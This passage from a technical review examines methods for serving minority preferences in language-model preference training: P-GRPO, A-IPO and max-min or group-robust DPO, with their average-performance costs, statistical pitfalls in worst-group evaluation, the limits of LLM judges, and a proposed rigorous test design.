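Personalised training can instead use one language model for everyone. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO reinforces responses that score above the average of their group, which is a batch of responses to one prompt, not a group of people. The personalised version, P-GRPO, instead compares each response's score with past scores for users with similar preferences.

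Suppose responses for one cluster of users have scored 0.3 on average, and two new responses score 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO discourages the first because it is below the batch's average of 0.45. P-GRPO reinforces both because they are above the cluster's past average.

Wang, Peters and colleagues tested this on predicting which film a user would watch next, with ten clusters based on age, gender and occupation:

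| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, scaled separately for each cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | **75.7%** | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy by 3.8 points over GRPO and narrowed the gap slightly, but the paper doesn't give the worst cluster's accuracy. The benefit depended on meaningful clusters, since randomly assigned ones produced no gain. Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences from a user's choices, was almost as accurate as P-GRPO but had twice the gap.

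*A-IPO* tries to avoid user labels by using a separate module to infer the user's intention from the prompt. Training rewards responses that resemble that intention. On a dataset of cultural and community preferences, this raised GPT-2 Large's win rate to 68.1%, from 58.6% under DPO. When Wang, Ali and colleagues replaced the inferred intentions with a fixed average, the win rate fell to 58.4%, so inferring intentions seems to have produced the gain.

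Such guesses can be wrong in ways that matter to minorities. In one of the paper's examples, the model must say which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and it is expected to take his likely cultural background into account. Wang, Ali and colleagues warn that wrong inferences could reinforce stereotypes. A prompt about fixing a bicycle may also give no clue whether the user likes short answers.

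### Comparisons with DPO and worst-group training

None of these six methods was tested against max-min or group-robust training in the paper that introduced it. Four were compared directly with DPO or use DPO throughout.

| Method | What it needs to know about the user | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | Which group's model to use | DPO, supervised fine-tuning, prompting |
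| MixDPO | Nothing | DPO |
| WAPA | A personal profile | DPO with labels chosen in other ways |
| Country reward models | Country | Ordinary fine-tuning, another group-preference method |
| P-GRPO | A profile or history, plus a cluster during training | GRPO, GDPO, variational preference learning |
| A-IPO | Nothing beyond the prompt | DPO, GDPO, supervised fine-tuning, prompting |

Oh and colleagues discuss group-robust training but don't run it. SharedRep-RLHF has been compared directly with ordinary max-min training, but it is itself a max-min method.

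The published results can't be compared directly because the papers measure different things. GDPO's main result is a distance between distributions, MixDPO's subgroup results are raw margins, and WAPA's are errors in predicting simulated people's choices. None of these can be converted into the minority win rates reported for MaxMin-RLHF or the worst-group accuracy reported for GR-IPO.

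## How much average performance does protecting the worst-off group cost?

Protecting the worst-off group can leave average performance unchanged if one response satisfies everyone. It lowers average performance substantially when a small group wants the opposite of what everyone else wants and the model can't tell who is asking. Most published tests resemble the first case, so this section starts with the second.

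### The 80/20 example

In the earlier example, 80% of annotators preferred response A and 20% preferred response B. Ordinary DPO settles at a margin of 1.386, with an average loss of 0.500. Max-min training settles at a margin of 0, where the average loss and each group's loss are all 0.693. Compared with DPO, max-min training lowers the minority's loss by 0.916 and raises the average loss by 0.193.

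A developer who wants some protection, but not that much, can minimise a mixture:

k × (worst group's loss) + (1 − k) × (average loss)

Setting k = 0 gives ordinary DPO, and k = 1 gives max-min training. While the minority has the higher loss, it counts once as the worst group and again in the average, so its total weight is k + 0.2(1 − k). The majority's weight is 0.8(1 − k), and training settles at the margin m where σ(m) equals that weight. At k = 0.25, σ(m) = 0.6, so the margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

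The last column below shows how often a fully trained model would give B if β were 0.1 and the reference model gave both responses equally often.

| k | Margin | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss | Minority's accuracy | Model gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 | 0% | 1 time in a million |
| 0.1 | 0.944 | 0.329 | 1.273 | 0.517 | 0% | 1 time in 13,000 |
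| 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.592 | 0% | 1.7% |
| 0.33 | 0.144 | 0.624 | 0.768 | 0.652 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.375 to 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | Tie | 50% |

At k = 0.375 both groups have a weight of 0.5 and the model becomes indifferent. Higher values of k change nothing, because a negative margin would make the majority the worst-off group.

A little protection for the minority barely raises the average loss. Going from k = 0 to k = 0.1 lowers the minority's loss by 0.336 and raises the average by only 0.017, while going from 0.25 to 0.375 lowers the minority's loss by 0.223 and raises the average by 0.101. The first increase is small because ordinary DPO (k = 0) minimizes the average loss, and the curve is flat at its minimum. At any k, a further small reduction in the minority's loss raises the average by k / (1 − k) times that reduction, which is 0.11 times at k = 0.1 and 0.60 times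 at k = 0.375.

A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss these changes. Accuracy is 100% for the majority, 0% for the minority and 80% overall for every k below 0.375, even though at k = 0.33 the minority's loss has more than halved and the model gives B about as often as people prefer it. At k = 0.375 the responses tie, and the minority's accuracy depends on how the developer scores ties.

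Real datasets contain many pairs with different splits, so accuracy would change in several steps instead of one. But the pairs on which the majority is most united would change last. Choosing k sensibly therefore requires checking each group's loss, or what the model writes, as well as accuracy.

### Smaller minorities cost more to protect

Max-min training ends at a margin of 0 on an opposed pair whatever the minority's size, so the average cost is highest when the minority is smallest:

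| Minority's share | Average loss, ordinary DPO | Average loss, max-min | Increase | k at which the model becomes indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.673 | 0.693 | 0.020 | 0.167 |
| 20% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.375 |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.693 | 0.495 | 0.474 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.495 |

With a 1% minority, the share of people who get the response they prefer falls from about 99% to 50%.

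These figures apply only to pairs on which the groups completely disagree. If the groups agree on all other pairs, the drop in average performance over the whole dataset is proportional to the share of contested pairs. For a 20% minority that disagrees with the majority on 4% of pairs, the average loss rises by 0.04 × 0.193, or about 0.008. The majority's accuracy falls by 2 percentage points if ties count as half right. Average performance will therefore drop only slightly on a test made up mostly of uncontested pairs, even if the majority's performance drops a lot on the contested ones.

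### The trade-off parameter in GR-DPO

Ramesh and colleagues warn that their worst-case objective might be "overly conservative" and lower average performance. In their appendix, they propose the same kind of mixture as above, with χ in place of k, but let the developer choose how much each group counts in the average. If both groups count equally, the 80/20 pair ends at a margin of 0 for every value of k, because equal weighting alone already produces that margin. The parameter offers a compromise on this pair only if the average gives the majority more weight.

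The mixture also stops any group from losing all its influence, because a group with weight μ in the average always keeps at least (1 − k)μ of the total weight. This would help in the earlier case where GR-DPO gave almost all the weight to a group that split 60/40 on every pair. With two groups that count equally in the average and k = 0.5, the other group would keep at least 25% of the weight.

Ramesh's team tested GR-IPO with six values of k on their synthetic problem. As k rose from 0 to 1, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. However, the k = 0 setting weighted groups inversely to their size instead of using ordinary IPO, so the results don't show the full increase in average loss from switching from ordinary training to the worst-case objective.

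The trade-off may not have come from a difference in tastes, either. In the main synthetic set-up of Ramesh and colleagues, the formulas give both groups identical rewards for every action. The groups conflict only because the features are ordered differently for each group, but the model must use the same four weights for both. A more flexible model could serve both groups perfectly. If the test of k used this set-up, as it appears to, the trade-off it measured came from the model's inflexibility.

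Ramesh's team also say that their approach has no significant advantage over standard methods when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn. This is because groups with equal losses keep equal weights. If the groups are also the same size, the method is equivalent to ordinary DPO, so it neither lowers average performance nor helps the worst-off group.

For their test on Gemma-2B, they report the worst group's accuracy and plot each country's loss but give no average accuracy, so the test doesn't settle how much protecting the worst-off group lowers average performance on real survey data. They leave the question of how to choose k for a particular application to future work.

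### What the majority gave up in MaxMin-RLHF

The table shows results from the Tulu2-7B experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues. Each figure is the max-min model's win rate minus that of a single-reward baseline, in percentage points. Rows marked "best baseline" use whichever of the four single-reward baselines did best on that row's measure.

| | P1: simple or expert | P2: concise or informative | P3: friendly or unfriendly |
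|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, against best baseline | −0.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Majority, against 1:1 baseline | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| Average of both groups, against best baseline | +4.8 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| Average for a 10:1 population, against best baseline | +1.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The majority lost about a point at most, and the plain average of the two groups rose in every case. If the average is weighted for a population with ten majority members per minority member, the gains shrink and P2 shows a small loss. All of these differences except perhaps the largest are well within the noise of a 50-prompt test.

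Compatibility between the groups' preferences does not seem to explain why protecting the worst-off group sacrificed so little performance. In P1 and P3, the instructions that defined the groups directly oppose each other. Only P2 leaves much room for compromise, since an answer can be to the point and still include the necessary background. If compatibility explained the results, P2 should have had the smallest loss, but it had the largest loss for the majority and the smallest gain in the average.

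The baselines suggest a better explanation, which is that the majority had little to lose because it had gained almost nothing from dominating the data. Moving from a 1:1 to a 10:1 mix of users should have helped the majority, but its win rate changed by only −0.9 points on P1, +0.2 on P2 and +0.1 on P3. Perhaps the training was too weak to bring out the conflict, or 50 prompts were too few to detect it. Either way, the experiment doesn't show that a directly opposed minority can be protected with little loss of average performance.

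### When protection looks cheap

The film-review test is a case where protection really could be free, because short, positive reviews suited both groups.

In other cases, protecting the worst-off group seems to do little harm to average performance because of how the researchers calculate the average. In the 80/20 example, max-min training worsens the average loss from 0.500 to 0.693 if every person counts equally, but improves it from 0.916 to 0.693 if each group counts equally.

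Compared with ordinary DPO, the min-max method from Chidambaram and colleagues lowered the average regret of the four inferred groups from 0.99 to 0.43 on the survey answers and from 1.40 to 1.30 on the personality data. These averages weight every group equally, so they don't show whether the average person was better off.

Naming the group in the prompt can also remove the conflict between average and worst-group performance, as in the five-country survey test, but developers then have to find out which group the user belongs to.

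Average performance can also fall sharply. In the dialogue test of SharedRep-RLHF described earlier, the minority's score rose by 0.055 and the majority's fell by 0.210 compared with ordinary max-min training. With a 1% minority, almost everyone was worse off. Both methods had a max-min objective, so this doesn't measure the loss from moving away from average-case training, but it does show that an attempt to help a minority can badly hurt everyone else.

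### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from choosing between existing models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes from leaderboards such as LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers. A maximal lottery is a random mixture of models that no single model would beat in pairwise votes. The robust version also guards against changes in the mix of voters, and a parameter ρ controls how much protection it gives.

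As ρ increased, the worst group's win rate on held-out votes improved, while the best-served groups' win rates fell modestly. The robust mixture did this by adding a few models that did comparatively well with the worse-served groups. It also held up better on new data. On LMArena, the gap between training and held-out win rates was about 6% for the standard lottery and 2% at ρ = 1. So part of the apparent loss on the training votes may be overfitting that would not have helped anyone. The study didn't tune any models, though, and a single tuned model may not be able to match a mixture of different models.

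Results from speech recognition suggest that some of the loss in average performance is avoidable. *CTC-DRO* (2025) found that standard group-robust training put nearly all the weight on one language for long periods. Its method smooths the worst-case objective and keeps the weights steadier. Removing either of the method's two main components raised the worst language's error rate by up to 171.6% and the average error rate by up to 302.9%. The smoothing mattered more for both error rates. Poorly controlled weights can thus hurt average performance without helping the worst-off group, so they are worth monitoring in GR-DPO too.

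A developer might also accept a lower average in return for a gain that isn't real. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) studied attempts to help the worst-off group by changing the prompt instead of the model. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the best of 36 prompts improved the worst group's score by 1.9 percentage points, but chance alone would have given the best prompt an apparent gain of 2.7 points. In a multilingual test, the language that started out worst gained 6.1 points, but the worst-group score did not rise significantly because another language became the worst. Looking only at the worst-group score can therefore make a worthless change look useful or hide a real improvement for a particular group.

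Errors in the references of the 2025 survey *RLHF* are another reason to discount its claim that GR-DPO narrowed the gap between groups without lowering average performance. The survey attributes GR-DPO to a paper by three people who did not write the GR-DPO paper, and it lists the wrong authors for DPO.

### Is a lower average worth accepting?

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, connect this question to a long-standing divide between maximising average welfare, for which they cite the economist John Harsanyi, and protecting minorities from harm, for which they cite the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi argued that people who had an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society should make the worst position as good as possible, because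 the stakes are too high to gamble. In the 80/20 example, Harsanyi's approach favours always giving A if everyone cares equally, while Rawls's favours giving each response half the time.

One argument for accepting a lower average is that each minority member gains more than each majority member loses. In the 80/20 example, slightly reducing the margin m from its ordinary DPO value lowers each minority member's loss four times as much as it raises each majority member's. This ratio is e^m, so it falls to one as m approaches 0, which makes the argument stronger for moderate protection than for going all the way to max-min.

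The average loss is also a poor measure of average welfare, because comparisons record little about how much people care. In an earlier example, 10% of people found a response offensive, but DPO favoured it because the other 90% slightly preferred it. Protecting the minority in that case would raise the average reward, even though it would also raise the average loss.

Average performance also doesn't show who gets the bad answers. If a model's mistakes are random, everyone gets some bad answers and some good ones, but if it always sides with the majority, the same people get bad answers every time their group disagrees, and a good average doesn't compensate them.

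Max-min training gives no weight to how much other people lose, so a tiny gain for the worst-off 1% of users would justify a large loss for the other 99%. Rawls intended his principle of prioritizing the worst-off for the basic institutions of a society, and it is much less convincing for decisions such as whether a chatbot should use bullet points.

The group with the lowest score may be hard to predict, or its test sample may have lowered its score by chance, even if the model doesn't serve it badly. Protecting that group would then reduce performance for the majority without helping anyone.

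Max-min training could also reward manipulation. An and Du discuss how annotators can misreport their preferences to influence the result if they understand how the system combines them. Under a max-min objective, a small group could gain influence by exaggerating how badly the model serves it. Average-case training can be manipulated too, but a group that supplies 1% of the data has much less power to do so.

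Some minority preferences don't deserve protection, such as a preference for answers that help people hurt others. According to An and Du, combining goals such as max-min fairness with strict safety limits is an open problem. They also ask who should choose the weights in the objective, and how other people can challenge that choice.

Full max-min protection seems hard to justify for everyday tastes in length or tone when groups want opposite things. Letting users say what they want would be better, as would using a small k, which provides some protection with little loss in average performance. The case for accepting a larger loss is much stronger when the majority's preferred answer would humiliate or endanger the minority. Preference pairs alone don't show which situation applies, so someone has to judge.

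A developer could make the judgement explicit by minimising the average loss while setting a maximum loss for every group. In the 80/20 example, a maximum of 0.916 produces the same model as k = 0.25. People affected by the result would probably find such a limit easier to understand and dispute than a value of k.

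## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Most published gains for minorities are between 1 and 15 percentage points, and most of the tests are too small to measure gains of that size reliably. Larger tests would reduce chance error, but not the errors caused by judges who misread a group, annotators who contradict themselves, or training settings that differ between methods.

### Fifty prompts

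Chakraborty and colleagues calculated their Tulu2-7B win rates from the same 50 prompts for every model. If each prompt gave one win or loss, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would stretch 14 points either way.

However, GPT-4 must have judged at least some prompts more than once. One of the reported win rates is 51.97%, which no number of wins out of 50 can produce. Without ties, this figure requires at least 127 judgments, 66 of them wins. Each group had ten test users, so perhaps GPT-4 judged each prompt once per user.

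Repeated judgments reduce the error only if they are at least partly independent. With m judgments per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error is about

√(0.25 × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (50m))

With ten judgments per prompt, this gives 2.2 points if ρ is 0, 5.2 if ρ is 0.5 and 7.1 if ρ is 1. A high correlation seems likely because all the simulated users in a group followed the same instruction.

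If each win rate has a standard error of 5.2 points and the two are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 7.4 points. The P1 minority's 14.9-point gain over the 10:1 baseline is about twice that, which makes it borderline statistically significant. The 1:1 baseline is a fairer comparison, and the 8.0-point gain over it is barely larger than the standard error. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only totals, without confidence intervals.

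This problem is common. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes error estimates too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. Correcting this would make their confidence intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

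A model can also answer the same prompt well on one attempt and badly on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging over several answers per prompt is therefore an easy way to reduce the noise.

### How many comparisons would be enough?

Suppose one model's true win rate is p₁ and another's is p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each model needs about

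n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent comparisons. If the first model wins 55% of the time:

| Second model's win rate | Comparisons needed per model |
|---|---|
| 70% | 160 |
| 65% | 370 |
| 60% | 1,530 |
| 57% | 9,700 |

These numbers apply to each group separately, so 1,530 comparisons from the whole population aren't enough if the minority supplied only 100 of them.

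Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easier to win than others for any model. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the number in the third row falls from 1,530 to about 760. These paired calculations seem to work in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) took three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points, calculated how many questions were needed for 80% power, and repeatedly drew samples of that size. The tests detected the difference 80–83% of the time.

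Subgroup results often rest on far less data, such as the 21 or so examples that a 5% group would have in the tests by Imai and colleagues. If a model ordered 13 of those 21 correctly, its accuracy would be 62%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 79%. (This is a Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". *meval* (2025), a toolbox for subgroup analysis, uses it for accuracy.)

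Small samples can also make differences look large. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which asked people to compare models' marketing ideas, the best and worst models were about 0.5 apart on the rating scale for both men and women. For non-binary respondents, with a sample of only 128, two models were about 1.7 apart. The paper reasonably attributes this to sampling noise, but that also means we don't know what those respondents preferred.

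### The worst group's score is biased downward

Suppose a model orders 60% of pairs correctly for each of five groups, and a researcher tests it on 100 pairs per group. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the five measured scores. If the scores are independent, the lowest will by chance be an average of 1.16 standard errors below 60%, so the expected worst-group accuracy is about 54%.

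The table shows the expected worst-group accuracy when every group's true accuracy is 60%:

| Pairs per group | 2 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.1% | 51.9% | 49.3% | 47.1% |
| 100 | 57.2% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| 500 | 58.8% | 57.5% | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| 2,000 | 59.4% | 58.7% | 58.3% | 58.0% |

The best-to-worst gap has the opposite bias. With five groups and 100 pairs each, the expected measured gap is 11 points even if the real gap is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that standard measures of differences between groups have this problem when some groups are small, and provides a corrected estimator.

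The bias often doesn't cancel out when two training methods are compared on the same groups, because it is largest when the groups have similar accuracies. Suppose ordinary DPO has a true accuracy of 55% for one group and 70% for the other four, while a group-robust method has 60% for all five. The robust method improves the worst group's accuracy by 5 points. But with 100 pairs per group, the expected measured worst-group scores are about 55% for DPO and 54% for the robust method, so the real gain would look like a small loss. Published tests may therefore sometimes understate what group-robust training achieves.

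One remedy is to use one half of the test data to find the worst group and the other half to score it, then swap the halves and average the two results. In the example where every group is at 60%, this gives the right answer on average. But a researcher may pick the wrong group from the first half, and then the result will be too high.

Another remedy is a confidence interval for the minimum. Its lower end can be the lowest of the groups' ordinary lower limits. The upper end needs stricter limits, because any one of the groups could have scored low by chance. Suppose five groups score 54%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 66% on 100 pairs each. The lower end is 54 − 1.96 × 4.98, or 44%, and the upper end is 54 + 2.58 × 4.98, or 67%. That interval is wide enough to include most of the worst-group gains in this literature. Resampling the data and recalculating the worst score is an unsafe shortcut. *De-biasing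 "bias" measurement* finds that intervals made this way for differences between groups miss the true value far too often.

A third approach makes each group's estimate less noisy by using data from the other groups. *SureMap* (2024) explains that a group's own average is unbiased but unreliable in small samples, while the overall average is more stable but usually wrong for any particular group. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations by modelling the groups together. But these methods can pull the estimate for a small group with unusual preferences towards the overall average, and so hide the loss the test was meant to find. Researchers who use them should publish the raw group scores too.

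### GPT-4 playing a minority annotator

The Tulu2-7B win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments of what each group wants. With real groups, researchers would need to check such judgments against the members' own.

The best recent evidence from checks of this kind is discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared how 23 open models and 971 human annotators rated short texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. Without demographic instructions, the instruction-tuned models matched the ratings of white annotators better than those of Black or Asian annotators, and the ratings of college-educated annotators better than those of less educated ones.

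Telling a tuned model to answer as a member of a group often made this worse. On offensiveness, the instruction reduced the match with Black annotators by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with Asian annotators and women by about 0.035 each. The models seem to have exaggerated or invented differences. The figures below show how far each group's offensiveness ratings were from the average annotator's, and how far the instruction moved the models' ratings, with ratings also scaled from 0 to 1:

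| Group named in the prompt | Real difference | Shift in tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Larger models matched annotators better overall, but they didn't respond better to demographic instructions. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the task was rating short texts rather than comparing chatbot answers. The results may therefore not carry over fully to the tests in this literature.

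More capable models can fail too. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found Reddit comments. When the model played people aged 50 and over, its estimate was off by 28 percentage points on average. Most of the improvement came from correcting the model's ratings with a small random sample of real people's ratings, which reduced the error to under 6 points. Collecting more of the real ratings from groups the model predicted badly reduced the error for people over 50 slightly further, but increased the average error across age groups.

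People with unusual preferences are also hard to simulate. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of an annotator's past choices on Anthropic's HH data, in some cases with the annotator's own explanations. This improved predictions by up to 9.9 points. But people whose choices differed more from the consensus remained harder to predict, and a test of minority preferences depends most on predicting those people accurately.

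Even with a lot of information about a user, a language model judge can perform badly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. A language model given relevant facts about each person predicted their clear preferences only 59.6% of the time.

Suppose a judge agrees with a group's members on a share a of comparisons, and its errors don't favour either model. A true win rate of W then appears as

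0.5 + (2a − 1)(W − 0.5)

If the judge agrees with a group's preferences 60% of the time (*a* = 0.6), true win rates of 55% and 60% appear as 51% and 52%. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 comparisons per model, instead of the 1,530 needed with a judge that always agrees. The judge can also create a gap between groups where none exists. If it agrees with the majority 80% of the time but with the minority only 60%, a model that wins 65% of the time with both groups will appear to win 59% with the majority and 53% with the minority.

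Judges' errors often favour one side. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict 55.4% of the time, more often than if the judges had chosen at random. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by 3 to 8 points. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the position bias, but it doesn't improve a judge's understanding of a group.

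### People contradict themselves

Accuracy has a ceiling below 100% because people don't always make the same choice twice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%.

That doesn't mean that the best possible model would score 68%. Suppose people have a fixed preference on every pair but make a random mistake 20% of the time. Their two choices will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, yet a model that knew their true preferences would match 80% of their labels. Alternatively, suppose they have a firm preference on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their choices again agree 68% of the time, but now no model can expect to beat 68%. The ceiling is somewhere between these two cases:

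| Strength of first choice | Same choice on repeat | Possible ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) | 59–71% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) | 68–80% |

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) treats the roughly 63% agreement between annotators on Anthropic's HH data as a ceiling for its method, which scored 57–62%. By the same reasoning, the real ceiling could be as high as 75%, so the method may have had more room to improve than the paper suggests.

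*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant study of repeated choices, used a different kind of question, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, with six of the comparisons repeated in every session. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, and more often when there were more trade-offs.

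People whose answers and apparent decision rules were both unstable were harder to predict than people who were stable in both respects. Error rates for the unstable people were 16 points higher with models trained on each person's own choices and 5 points higher with one model trained on pooled choices. The individual models also tended to get worse over time for the unstable people. Keswani and colleagues argue that some of this instability may come from people changing their minds for good reasons, not from carelessness. If so, a model that accurately learned someone's old preferences could score badly on their new ones.

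Inconsistent choices could therefore give groups different accuracy ceilings, just as disagreement within a group can. Suppose a perfect model would score 90% on the majority's labels and 75% on the minority's, while guessing would score 50% on both. A model that scores 82% and 70% has achieved 80% of the possible improvement over guessing for each group, since (82 − 50) / (90 − 50) and (70 − 50) / (75 − 50) are both 0.8, even though its raw accuracies are 12 points apart.

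Nobody seems to have measured these ceilings by demographic group for chatbot preferences. One hint that they could differ is that in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), people aged 55 and over called a comparison a tie 12.5% of the time, against 9.7% for people aged 18 to 34. Ties aren't contradictions, but people who see less difference between two answers would probably also choose between them less consistently.

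### Different settings, small models

Training itself adds noise. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each method, and tested it on school maths problems. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, and one was significantly worse.

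DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With one training run per method, the difference between two equally good methods would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. Five runs per method would reduce this to 1.4 points. Li also found a software bug that had made runs with different seeds identical, so a paper can list several seeds without having measured any variation between them.

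The best method also depended on the model's size. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, scored 10 points below DPO on maths accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points above it at 7 billion. These exact numbers don't transfer to minority preferences, but they are a good reason not to assume that a gain on GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter model would hold on a larger one.

Papers on minority preferences rarely hold everything else fixed when they compare a new method with a baseline. GR-IPO used twice the learning rate of the IPO baseline, and Imai and colleagues report two DPO baselines on the same dataset that differ by 7.6 points. A developer who tries ten settings for a new method and one for DPO will tend to find an improvement even if the two are equally good. Readers also have no shared benchmark for comparing max-min training, group-robust DPO and the alternatives.

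No published test seems to have measured whether preference tuning makes a frontier model (one of the most capable available) lose a minority's preferences. Outside researchers would need the model from both before and after tuning, and developers of closed models don't normally release the earlier version.

The closest evidence comes from Petrova and colleagues, who had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 leading models of the time. Age divided people more than ethnicity or politics did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. Having real people judge capable models is a big improvement on most of the tests above, but the study compares finished products, so it can't show whether tuning caused the differences.

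Even this dataset has few votes per model pair from small groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* used a version of it with 15 models, in which the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes. Fifteen models make 105 possible pairs, so that group cast an average of about 13 votes per pair.

### A test that could settle a comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a group-robust method protects minorities better than ordinary DPO. A convincing test could work like this:

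1. Choose about five groups before training, and publish how many annotators and comparisons each one supplied. Use real people, and include at least one group defined by a shared preference, such as liking short answers, instead of by demographics. Keep some annotators entirely out of training.
2. Train ordinary DPO, DPO weighted by group size and the group-robust method on the same comparisons, from the same reference model. Also train one model on each group alone, to show what was achievable.
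3. Give every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, including β, and use the same rule to choose the final checkpoint. Train at least five seeds per method, check that the seeds produce different models, and repeat the experiment at a second model size.
4. Measure ranking accuracy for each group, with separate figures for pairs on which the groups disagree. Then have members of each group compare new answers from the robust model with answers from ordinary DPO, and answers from ordinary DPO with answers from the untuned model. Spread the comparisons across seeds and randomise the order of the answers.
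5. Use a language model as a judge only to supplement human judgments, after checking it against each group's own choices. Publish its agreement with each group.
6. Ask some annotators the same questions again a few days later, so that each group's accuracy can be compared with its own ceiling.

The test would need roughly these numbers for each group:

| Purpose | Needed per group |
|---|---|
| Detect that members prefer one model's answers 55% of the time | 780 comparisons |
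| The same, corrected for testing five groups | 1,160 comparisons |
| Estimate ranking accuracy to within 3 points | 1,020 pairs |
| Estimate how often people repeat their choices to within 5 points | 330 repeated pairs |

The two model comparisons in step 4 would take about 2,320 human judgments per group, or 11,600 for five groups. This is feasible, since Petrova and colleagues collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each of 22 groups. These figures hold only if the judgments are independent, so it is better to ask many people a few questions each. If each person made ten comparisons with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test would need nearly twice as many judgments.

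The report should give each group's score with an uncertainty interval that accounts for prompts and annotators appearing more than once. It should name the smallest group and the worst-off group, using separate data to identify the worst-off one. It should also include one average that weights each person equally and one that weights each group equally. The developer should define success in advance. One reasonable rule is that the smallest group must clearly prefer the new model's answers to ordinary DPO's, and the population as a whole must choose them at least 48% of the time.
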